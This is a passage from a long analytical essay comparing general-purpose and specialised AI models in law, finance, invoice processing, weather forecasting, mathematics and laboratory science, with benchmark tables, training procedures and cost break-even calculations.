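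Much of what the trained model learned was general skill rather than law. On a test with about 10,000 criteria, it met 243 more because it stopped rounding figures and making poor calculations, 185 more because it used its tools properly and always produced a finished document, and 70 more because it kept to the facts in the file. A developer of general models would want all of these improvements in its next release, so they are a poor basis for a lasting lead.

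In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, its first post-trained open-weight model. The starting point was Kimi K3, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Fireworks again helped with the training. Harvey describes a process that amounts to the following:

1. The agent receives one of about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a partner's request, a client's files and an expert rubric.
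2. It makes eight separate attempts. In each one it searches the files, reads documents, drafts the work and saves it.
3. A grading model, Kimi K2.6, marks every attempt against the rubric, which has 50 criteria on average.
4. The attempt earns a reward for the share of criteria it met and for the number of underlying legal issues it solved, plus a bonus if it met every criterion.
5. The training program compares each reward with the average for the eight attempts. It then adjusts the model so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average ones less likely.

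Suppose the eight attempts have an average reward of 0.80. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in an attempt that earned 0.92, and less likely to repeat what it did in one that earned 0.65. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already do well sometimes, and a better general model gives it more good attempts to reinforce.

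The training also slightly favoured shorter documents to keep costs down. It took more than 10,000 attempts and used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months. That is a lot for a legal software company but very little compared with the cost of developing a leading general model. Harvey used no customer data.

Fireworks gives the scores before and after. The last two tests in the table come from other companies, and Tenet was not trained on either.

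| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks passed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |

Tenet cost $5.92 per LAB task, compared with $5.62 for Kimi K3. It ranked first on LAB Contracts but second on LAB, so it never had the overall lead that Harvey's system held in 2024. Its first place is also fragile, because the gain on LAB Contracts was only one task in a private test set of 50.

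The transfer to unfamiliar tests is the best evidence that Tenet had learned more than how to score well with one grader, but a difference in testing software explains part of its 15-point lead over Kimi K3 on APEX Agents. Harvey ran Tenet with its own software, while the 58.8% for Kimi K3 was published by Mercor, the test's maker. With Harvey's software, Kimi K3 scored 67.5% without the additional training. Training therefore accounts for about 6.5 of the 15 points, close to the 6.2 points that Tenet gained on Redline Bench. On tests of legal knowledge, Tenet did about as well as Kimi K3. Unlike the 2024 model, which had gained knowledge of the law, Tenet mainly became better at carrying out legal work.

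### Frontier models since August

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which reports results on LAB's private tasks, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on November 19. All the models below are general-purpose.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | $0.12 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | $12.87 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | $4.14 |
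| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11.7% | $9.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | $21.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 |

Tenet is not on this list, and its 19.7% isn't directly comparable with these scores because Harvey has since corrected the private tasks and Vals AI has changed the software that runs them. Kimi K3 was tested on both versions, so its scores can be used for a rough conversion. Tenet would now score about 22% if it kept its 8.9-point lead over Kimi K3, or nearly 24% if the ratio between their scores stayed the same. Either figure would put it in fifth or sixth place, behind Gemini 4 Argon and several models from Meta.

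General models have therefore probably moved further ahead, about three months after Tenet's release. The margin is uncertain because the test has only 120 tasks, so five percentage points is six tasks. Muse Ember challenges the case for specialised models more seriously, because it passed a quarter of the tasks at about a fiftieth of Tenet's price in August.

Newer general models are not always better at legal work. Kimi K3.1 Pro did no better than its predecessor Kimi K3, Tenet's base model, so Moonshot's next release did not make Harvey's training redundant. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable general models available, passed only one task in twenty. A law firm still has to test a new model on legal tasks before adopting it.

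The ranking also depends on how the test treats invented facts. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication, even if the work meets every criterion. On this version, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15.0% of tasks and Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1%. On Vals AI's version, Muse Wonder Full scored 23.3%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 came first on Artificial Analysis's version, with 20.8%. OpenAI had launched the first Astra for Law in September. According to *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026), it is GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and a search index of US cases, statutes and regulations, not a new model. It answered 54% of 200 legal research questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. In 2024 Harvey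 had found retrieval inadequate and trained case law into a model. Two years later OpenAI got a large improvement from retrieval and instructions alone, probably because the general model had become much better at using what it found.

Harvey has not given up general models, since it is a named customer for Astra for Law. It has released its own model, Tenet, only as a research preview, though The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as designed to displace OpenAI's models inside Harvey's product. A month after that release, OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how Harvey was using the general model to analyse and draft documents.

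Harvey can repeat the training whenever a better open-weight model appears, and reusing the practice tasks and rubrics makes each round cheaper than starting again. But Harvey also published LAB's main task set with its rubrics and invited AI developers to train on it, so competitors such as Google or OpenAI can use the same method on a stronger base model.

They can't do the same with a law firm's private files. In a separate experiment announced with Tenet, Harvey and the company Engram trained a small model, with 27 billion parameters, on about 100 million tokens of invented client files. The model wrote structured notes on the files and absorbed part of their content into its weights. It could then find relevant past work about as well as frontier models, at a tenth of the cost per query, because it no longer had to search the whole archive every time. A real archive, unlike this synthetic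 one, changes every day, so a firm would have to keep retraining the model. Even so, private knowledge seems a better basis for a lasting specialised model than general legal skill, and the hedge fund Bridgewater has already trained a model on its own private knowledge.

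## Finance: a firm's private judgement as training data

Finance also had an early model of its own that general models soon overtook. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (*BloombergGPT*, 2023) collected 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and pretrained the model from scratch on most of it. The model beat earlier general models on financial tasks. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a rival open-source project, estimated that training cost $2.67 million and warned that changes in the market would quickly make such a model outdated.

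GPT-4 came out in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its results with those Bloomberg had published and with those of small models that other researchers had trained for a single task. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
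| Judging tone towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT, which may explain why it scored higher on four of the five tasks. The small models still had the best scores by a wide margin on the headline and name tasks.

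Later finance models have had mixed results. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 open-weight models 45,964 quarterly company reports and asked them to predict how each company's shares would perform. As a group, the five finance models did better than the general models on the day the market first reacted, but had no reliable advantage a day later. General Qwen models produced the best individual results. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. The finance model Dianjin-R1-7B scored 15.8%, while Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 40.0%.

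BloombergGPT, however, was a weak test of private knowledge. Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of the training text, and 42% came from web pages, which other AI developers could also collect.

### Bridgewater's six tasks

Bridgewater published a more direct test in June 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, wanted to automate the first sorting of the news, research and email that reach the firm's investors every day. They tested models on six tasks:

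- Decide whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional.
- Decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of future interest rates.
- Decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question.
- Decide whether a research document contains anything beyond its recurring boilerplate, and find the last page of the new material.
- Find where the boilerplate begins in a document.
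- Find where the boilerplate begins in an email.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the judgement of Bridgewater's investors, so accuracy here does not measure whether the document later helped anyone make money.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | March 5 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
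| GPT 5.5 | April 23 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

The plain prompt only stated the task. For the expert prompt, Bridgewater's specialists wrote detailed instructions and redefined some of the tasks. A small company's stock market listing, for example, is financial news but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. The models did better once they could label such a story "relevant but uninteresting". Automatic methods of improving the prompts did not improve results further, and every model stayed below the 80% that investors wanted before trusting a system in their daily work.

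Su and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt can contain only what an expert can put into words. Bridgewater's investors considered an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant but one about his threat of new tariffs on China highly relevant, though both combine geopolitics and finance. Investors find such choices easy but struggle to state the rule they are using. Training on examples doesn't require them to state it, because the model can learn the pattern from their decisions.

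This is plausible, but the experts could evidently write down most of what the models lacked. Instructions raised GPT 5.5's accuracy by 29.7 percentage points, and the model Bridgewater trained scored only 6.5 points higher than GPT 5.5 with those instructions. Some of the remaining errors may also reflect disagreement among the investors themselves, which training would not remove.

### Correcting the labels and training the model

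Bridgewater first bought labelled examples from outside vendors, whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on these examples performed poorly, and their written reasoning revealed that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check everything would have been expensive, so Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a cheaper procedure:

1. Train a model on the vendors' labels.
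2. Have that model label the same documents again.
3. Send a document to an investor only if the model and the vendor disagree.
4. Train a new model on the corrected labels, and test it on documents kept out of the training.

A model can usually reproduce the labels it learned from. If it fails to reproduce one, either the document is difficult or the label conflicts with the others. The procedure should therefore catch isolated mistakes better than shared ones. If the vendors' staff had marked every article about Greenland as relevant, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen the error.

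Bridgewater then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model from Alibaba. The training compared several of the model's attempts at each example, as Harvey did with Tenet. The basic version greatly improved the model but did not reach 80%, so the team changed three things.

The largest gain came from rotating through the tasks, with each batch drawn from a single task. This gave 12.1% higher accuracy than mixing all the tasks in every batch. The attempts used for training come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained, so the training program weights them to correct for the difference. The team also capped these weights to keep a few attempts from dominating, which improved accuracy by 10.1%. Finally, the program penalised the model for drifting too far from a "teacher", an earlier copy of itself. Every 20 steps, the current model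 replaced the teacher, but only if it had just achieved its best score yet on a separate set of examples. This added 3.1% compared with keeping the original Qwen model as the teacher throughout. The three gains do not add up to a total because each has a different baseline.

The finished model was right 84.7% of the time. It made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5 with expert prompts and cost 13.8 times less per task.

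Both companies have a commercial interest in this result, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, and they ran the evaluation themselves. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service that Bridgewater used. The study compared a model trained on the investors' labels with models given only instructions, so it is better evidence for the value of the labels than for the choice of a smaller model. Filtering is also the kind of work that benefits most from training in one field. According to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of investment reasoning, finance training brings large gains in classification but does not close the gap with frontier models on complex reasoning.

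### When tuning pays for itself

Gartner's case for small models rested partly on their lower running costs, but a company must first pay to create a tuned model. The number of documents it needs to process before it recovers that money is:

break-even volume = cost of data and training ÷ (general model's cost per document − tuned model's cost per document)

Suppose, using two invented inputs, that data and training cost $200,000 and a frontier model costs one cent per document. With Bridgewater's ratio of 13.8, the tuned model costs about 0.07 cents per document and saves about 0.93 cents. The company breaks even after about 21.6 million documents, which would take almost six years at 10,000 documents a day. The table changes one or both of the invented inputs at a time and keeps the tuned model's running cost the same.

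| Assumption | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| Original example | 21.6 million |
| General model's price falls to 0.5 cents | 46.8 million |
| General model's price falls to 0.2 cents | 156.8 million |
| General model's price falls to 0.07 cents | Never |
| One round of retraining costs another $100,000 | 32.3 million |
| Price falls to 0.5 cents and one retraining is needed | 70.2 million |
| Each mistake avoided is worth 10 cents | 12.7 million |

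The last row includes the value of better accuracy. The tuned model makes 6.5 fewer mistakes per 100 documents, worth 0.65 cents per document in this example. If mistakes are expensive for a company, it may therefore have good reason to tune a model even if general models become very cheap.

In Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a test of questions about public company filings, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.9% at $4.22 per question, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap general model, scored 57.9% at $0.10, about one forty-second of the price. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, apparently a finance version of another cheap model, scored 54.9% at $0.04, compared with 30.3% for the ordinary Ling 3.0 Flash. Specialisation greatly improved that model, but the general GLM 5.3 Flash still scored three percentage points higher for six cents more per question.

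Projects can also cost far more than $200,000. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the information company Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for the final training run of its legal model, but about $40 million on the whole two-year effort, including staff and infrastructure. The model now handles only 5–10% of the AI requests in the company's legal assistant, mostly to analyse large collections of documents, while general models handle much of the rest. Retraining adds to the expense. The business software company C3 AI has repeated its training process over five generations of models as better open ones have appeared.

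### Whether private knowledge makes the lead last

In *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a *Financial Times* column published in Arabic, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) observe that earlier specialised models often matched only the previous generation of frontier models. They think Bridgewater's lead could last longer because it depends on confidential information and judgements that outside models cannot learn from. Raghu and colleagues had expected hedge funds to guard such knowledge, and a developer that received it could indeed build a competing product.

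Bridgewater argues that newer general models are barely improving at its tasks, but its figures show two very different rates of improvement. GPT gained 2.4 points between versions 5.4 and 5.5, which came out seven weeks apart. At that rate, a GPT model would have overtaken Bridgewater's in early September 2026. Claude Opus gained only 0.8 points in 16 weeks, and at that rate it would catch up near the end of 2028. Two pairs of models are too few to show which rate is more typical.

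The study predates several stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 series. Scores on Finance Agent, a test of finance questions, had risen unevenly by late October, from 43.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 65.4% with Gemini 4 Argon, from 53.9% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 58.6% with Opus 5.5, and from 51.8% with GPT 5.5 to 53.5% with GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the top scorer on a revised version of the test in November, at 69.5%. But the answers to these questions are in public documents, so a model could get much better at them without getting better at predicting what a Bridgewater investor would want to read.

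AI developers are meanwhile paying for financial expertise. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on its training data in October 2025. They earned $150 an hour for writing prompts and building spreadsheet models of deals such as restructurings and stock market listings. Mercor, a recruitment and data company, made financial advisers a similar offer of $90 to $150 an hour, according to *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (InvestmentNews, 2026).

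In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that models lack: how people do a task and how a particular company does it. Former bankers can teach a general model how to build a spreadsheet for a merger, because the method is much the same at every bank, but they are less able to teach it what Bridgewater considers interesting. Mercor, which investors valued at $20 billion in November 2026, profits from both kinds of knowledge because it supplies AI developers as well as companies that train their own models.

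A firm can also give a general model access to private information without training it. C3 AI tried this with its own programming system, which is absent from public training data. With documentation lookup alone, the pass rate on the company's coding tests was 11%. With agents and other tools, frontier models reached about 60%, but each answer took about two minutes. The general models could work with private knowledge, but it made them slower and less reliable.

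Bridgewater's labels will probably stay valuable longer than the model it trained on them. Like Harvey with its practice tasks, the firm can reuse them to train a better base model, including a frontier model if the developer allows further training. The advantage would then belong to the owner of the data, whichever model it chose.

### An invoice system in which the best model did worst

Companies can also overpay for general ability a task does not need. In the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), Rui Yang Teo describes an experiment at a company that processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors and refers those it cannot resolve to a person. They tested four combinations of models on the same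 44 invoices.

Of 44 invoices, the premium combination, with the strongest reasoning model available, resolved 91% without help, a budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved 100%. Every failure involved duplicate invoices, for which the system had to weigh five competing rules at once. The strongest model did not readily flag borderline matches that simpler models flagged.

The premium system failed on four invoices that the mid-priced one resolved. If the two were equally good, one of them would still do better on all four invoices one time in eight, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Teo describes the models by price and capability and does not mention training on invoices. The experiment therefore supports testing cheaper models, but it is not evidence for specialised ones.

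Cheaper models did not always save money either. In the fourth combination, the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. Computation per invoice rose by about 68%, because the reasoning model had to clean up badly extracted text before processing the invoice.

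## Weather forecasting and mathematics: two opposite outcomes

Bridgewater's model learned from judgements that no outsider could train on. By contrast, most of the training data for AI weather models are public, yet purpose-built networks still do the forecasting and no general model has displaced them. The opposite happened in mathematics. In 2024, systems designed for mathematics produced the best AI results on competition problems, and two years later general models were solving problems that had been open for decades.

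### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

A conventional forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's present state that combines new observations with an earlier forecast. A supercomputer then uses the physics of air, heat and moisture to calculate how that state will change. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of analysis but predicts the change using what it has learned from past weather.

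Most of these models learn from ERA5, a public reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, made it by feeding old observations into a single modern forecasting system, which fills in the places and heights where nobody was measuring. Google DeepMind's GraphCast used the years 1979 to 2017 and works as follows:

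1. It takes two states of the atmosphere, the present one and the one six hours earlier. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at 37 levels, for each of about a million points on a global grid.
2. It predicts the state six hours ahead.
3. In training, an algorithm compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
4. In a real forecast, the model takes its own prediction as the new present and repeats step 2. Forty repetitions give a ten-day forecast.

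*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) explains that ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), also uses each of its predictions as the input for the next. According to slides published by the climate research programme GEWEX (2026), ECMWF tests many designs on a coarse grid of about one degree and retrains the most promising at about 30 km. Training starts with ERA5 and ends with fine-tuning on the analyses that ECMWF uses for its daily forecasts.

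Early AI models produced maps that were too smooth because of how developers scored errors in training. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal odds. A forecast that puts all the rain on one town has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 400 if it is wrong, for an average of 200. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a squared error of 100. Training therefore favours the smoother forecast, even though it is certain to be wrong for both towns.

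Forecasters get round this by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. DeepMind's GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible state 12 hours ahead, so different noise leads to a different scenario. ECMWF trains its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, with a version of this score, where lower is better:

score = average distance between the forecasts and the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts

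For either town, an ensemble in which every forecast is 10 mm scores 10 − 0 = 10. A large ensemble in which half the forecasts are 0 mm and half are 20 mm scores 10 − 5 = 5. Lower scores are better, so the ensemble with realistic storms now gets the better score.

### Accuracy and cost against physics

The developers of all three systems compared them with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, which are widely considered the best in the world.

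| AI system | Accuracy | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2023) | Better on 90% of 1,380 measures | Ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip |
| GenCast (2024) | Better than the physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures | One 15-day scenario in eight minutes on one AI chip |
| AIFS ENS (2025) | Up to 20% better on many measures | Over ten times faster, with about a thousandth of the energy |

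Each measure in the GraphCast and GenCast tests combines a quantity, a height and a number of days ahead, so related measures tend to rise and fall together. The physics-based model works on a finer grid, with points about 9 km apart, against 28 to 31 km for these AI systems. Grid spacing matters for small, violent weather, and AI models have often underestimated the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. The computing figures exclude the computing needed for training, which is modest for a weather model, and for producing the analysis from which every forecast starts.

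### What weather services run in 2026

AIFS became an official ECMWF forecast on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). A new version that August corrected a problem with its rain forecasts. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts to run "side by side" with the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025).

The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a model it made by training GraphCast further on its own analyses. NOAA said a 16-day forecast needed 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based equivalent, although the first version was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones. NOAA also began running an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts and 31 physics-based ones.

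Neither agency has stopped using physics-based models. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model and AIFS together on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It had little choice about the timing because AIFS starts from the physics-based system's analyses, so any change in them makes the AI model's input differ from its training data. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that fine-tuning on data from the new system clearly improved the forecasts when both AI versions started from the new analysis. ECMWF plans its next physics upgrade for the second quarter of 2027, according to its slides (ECMWF, 2026).

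Forecasters also have a scientific reason to keep the physics. The new AIFS represents rising and sinking air much more realistically, but the ECMWF Newsletter reports that this did not directly improve its scores. A model can evidently score well while getting part of the atmosphere's circulation wrong, which could matter in weather unlike any in its training data.

With the May upgrade, ECMWF stopped running its experimental versions of GraphCast, FourCastNet and Aurora, which came from outside developers. It replaced these purpose-built networks with another purpose-built network that it could retrain whenever its own analyses changed.

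### From AlphaProof to general models

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind gave the problems to two systems built for the purpose. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It learned by trying to prove or disprove a huge number of statements, with rewards based on whether its proofs passed Lean's checks. A Gemini model had created the practice material by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram and a conventional program to work out what followed from them.

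Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the contest problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit and without Lean. Gemini was a general model, but it had considerable preparation for this kind of task. Google had trained it further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Purpose-built systems were still competitive. Harmonic, a start-up, reached the same standard that summer with Aristotle, which proves theorems in Lean.

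The clearest evidence for general models came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which this number grows at least as fast as *n* to the power of 1 + δ, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor equipped with software to search for proofs.

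A model "not trained specifically for mathematics" may still have had plenty of practice in it. Developers of reasoning models routinely use mathematical problems in post-training because a computer can mark the answers. The model was still a general one, and OpenAI did not have to design a new system for geometry.

Results then came quickly:

- Over the summer, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced ten results on long-standing problems, for about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.
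- In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for moving fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it took roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.
- On October 6 OpenAI released 372 more results. Most came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.
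- On October 26 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. This 1991 conjecture implies that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. Its proof in every dimension also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before.

In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that two public models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had also proved one of the ten results, the existence of "non-sofic" groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. This makes it unlikely that the results came from a hidden system built for mathematics, although choosing a promising problem is easier once somebody has announced that AI can solve it.

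The models still fail on most of the problems they try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get the 372 October results, a success rate of about 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000.

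### What Lean contributed

Lean's role in this work changed between 2024 and 2026, from a component the AI needed to a check on finished proofs.

| System | How general it was | Part played by Lean |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Built to write proofs in Lean | Gave the reward in training and checked the answers |
| AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Built for geometry | None |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | General model with extra preparation | None at the contest |
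| OpenAI's model, May 2026 | General model | None announced; mathematicians checked the proof |
| OpenAI's later models, 2026 | Internal versions of general models | Checked many proofs after the models had found them |

OpenAI had the local smoothing proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. Such speed was new. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a paper Meta published in May, with 26 textbooks translated into Lean, was full of errors. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. By November the agents could do it in 30 hours. The mathematics start-up Axiom Math has since formalised several other large bodies of work, so there is still room for specialised companies in this area.

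General models therefore replaced AlphaProof as the source of proofs but still rely on Lean, a narrow program that does not learn. The same arrangement appears in software that Lean has checked and in medical systems where a general model calls specialised models.

Lean can confirm only the statement written in it, so a person must still check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results. For the rest, readers depended on human checking, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the central theorem of six OpenAI papers from December, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also contain broader results, including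 that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

A checked proof can also be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that one of the summer papers buries its main idea, and that the Lean proof doesn't help him understand it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood objects that the unit-distance proof used ideas very similar to earlier ones without crediting them.

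### Why the outcomes differ

A mathematical problem and its proof can be written as text. One state of the atmosphere in GraphCast has about 236 million values. At three tokens per value, writing it down would take around 700 million tokens, hundreds of times more than a frontier model can usually read at once, and a ten-day forecast would need 40 such states. AlphaFold is a similar case because it predicts the positions of atoms in space after learning from decades of published protein structures. The size and form of such data are a strong reason not to use a chatbot as a weather model, but a weaker reason to expect purpose-built networks to remain in use indefinitely, since developers already train general models on images and sound and could add other kinds of data.

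The ease of checking answers explains much less of the difference, because answers can be checked well in both fields. In a March 2026 conversation published by OpenAI, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen discussed how AI can help most with mathematical problems when verification is strong. Every weather forecast can also be checked within days. This helps explain why AI advanced faster in both fields than in law, where the quality of a memo is partly a matter of opinion.

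A model learns differently from the two kinds of check. ERA5 contains the right answer to every training example, so a fairly small network can learn by reducing its error a little at a time. Lean can only accept or reject an attempted proof, so the model has to succeed sometimes to learn anything, as in Harvey's training of Tenet. It therefore helps to start with a model that already knows a lot of mathematics and can reason in language. Even AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and needed Gemini to produce its practice problems.

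Training on other subjects probably matters more, and there is some direct evidence for it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, trained small models on either general text or computer code before training them on mathematics. Those that started with code became better at mathematics, even when they couldn't write programs to help them. Programs and proofs both require a long series of exact steps, so practice in one could plausibly help with the other. Surprisingly, training on math-heavy research papers from an online archive brought no clear benefit, which suggests that material that looks closely related doesn't always help.

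The training method also affects how far a skill transfers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same general model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its reasoning in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at those subjects. The experiment tested transfer from mathematics rather than to it, but it suggests that training in one subject helps a model in another when the model practises a skill that both need.

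The model solved the unit-distance problem, a question in elementary geometry, with tools from algebraic number theory that geometers had not expected to be relevant. Its breadth within mathematics helped, because a system trained only on geometry, such as AlphaGeometry 2, could not have connected the two fields.

For weather, useful transfer has come from closely related data. Microsoft trained Aurora, one of the models that ECMWF stopped running, on several kinds of weather and climate data, then tuned it to forecast air pollution and ocean waves. Its developers found that training on more varied atmospheric data improved the forecasts. Nobody has shown a similar benefit from training on novels or legal documents. Weather models also have decades of their own training data, so data from other subjects has less to add.

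Cost is a disadvantage for general models in weather forecasting but hardly matters in mathematics. A service that issues 51 forecasts four times a day makes more than 74,000 a year, and each is useless if it arrives late. As with Bridgewater's documents, high volume spreads the cost of building a dedicated model over many uses. But a theorem needs only one proof. OpenAI could spend millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, and a proof that takes a month is worth as much as one that takes an hour.

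In each field, text, transfer and cost all favor the same type of AI, so comparing the two fields cannot show how much each factor contributes. A field where the factors favor different types would help separate their effects.

### General and specialised models in laboratory science

Laboratory science is partly such a field, because researchers write about it at length but often have to read evidence from images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on it in *Science Edge Evaluation*. Their benchmark, SEE, dates from August 2026, and they later added newer models. SEE contains 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science, based on published research and unpublished experiments. A typical question might show a spectrum or a microscope image and ask what the experiment supports. Experts removed or rewrote questions that a model could answer from the text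 alone.

The four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for the 24 general models. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9%. All four science models belong to one family, Intern, so the gap is weaker evidence against specialisation than its size suggests.

| Science model | Score |
|---|---|
| Intern-S2 | 32.8% |
| Intern-S2 Preview-397B | 29.0% |
| Intern-S2 Preview-35B | 22.0% |
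| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% |

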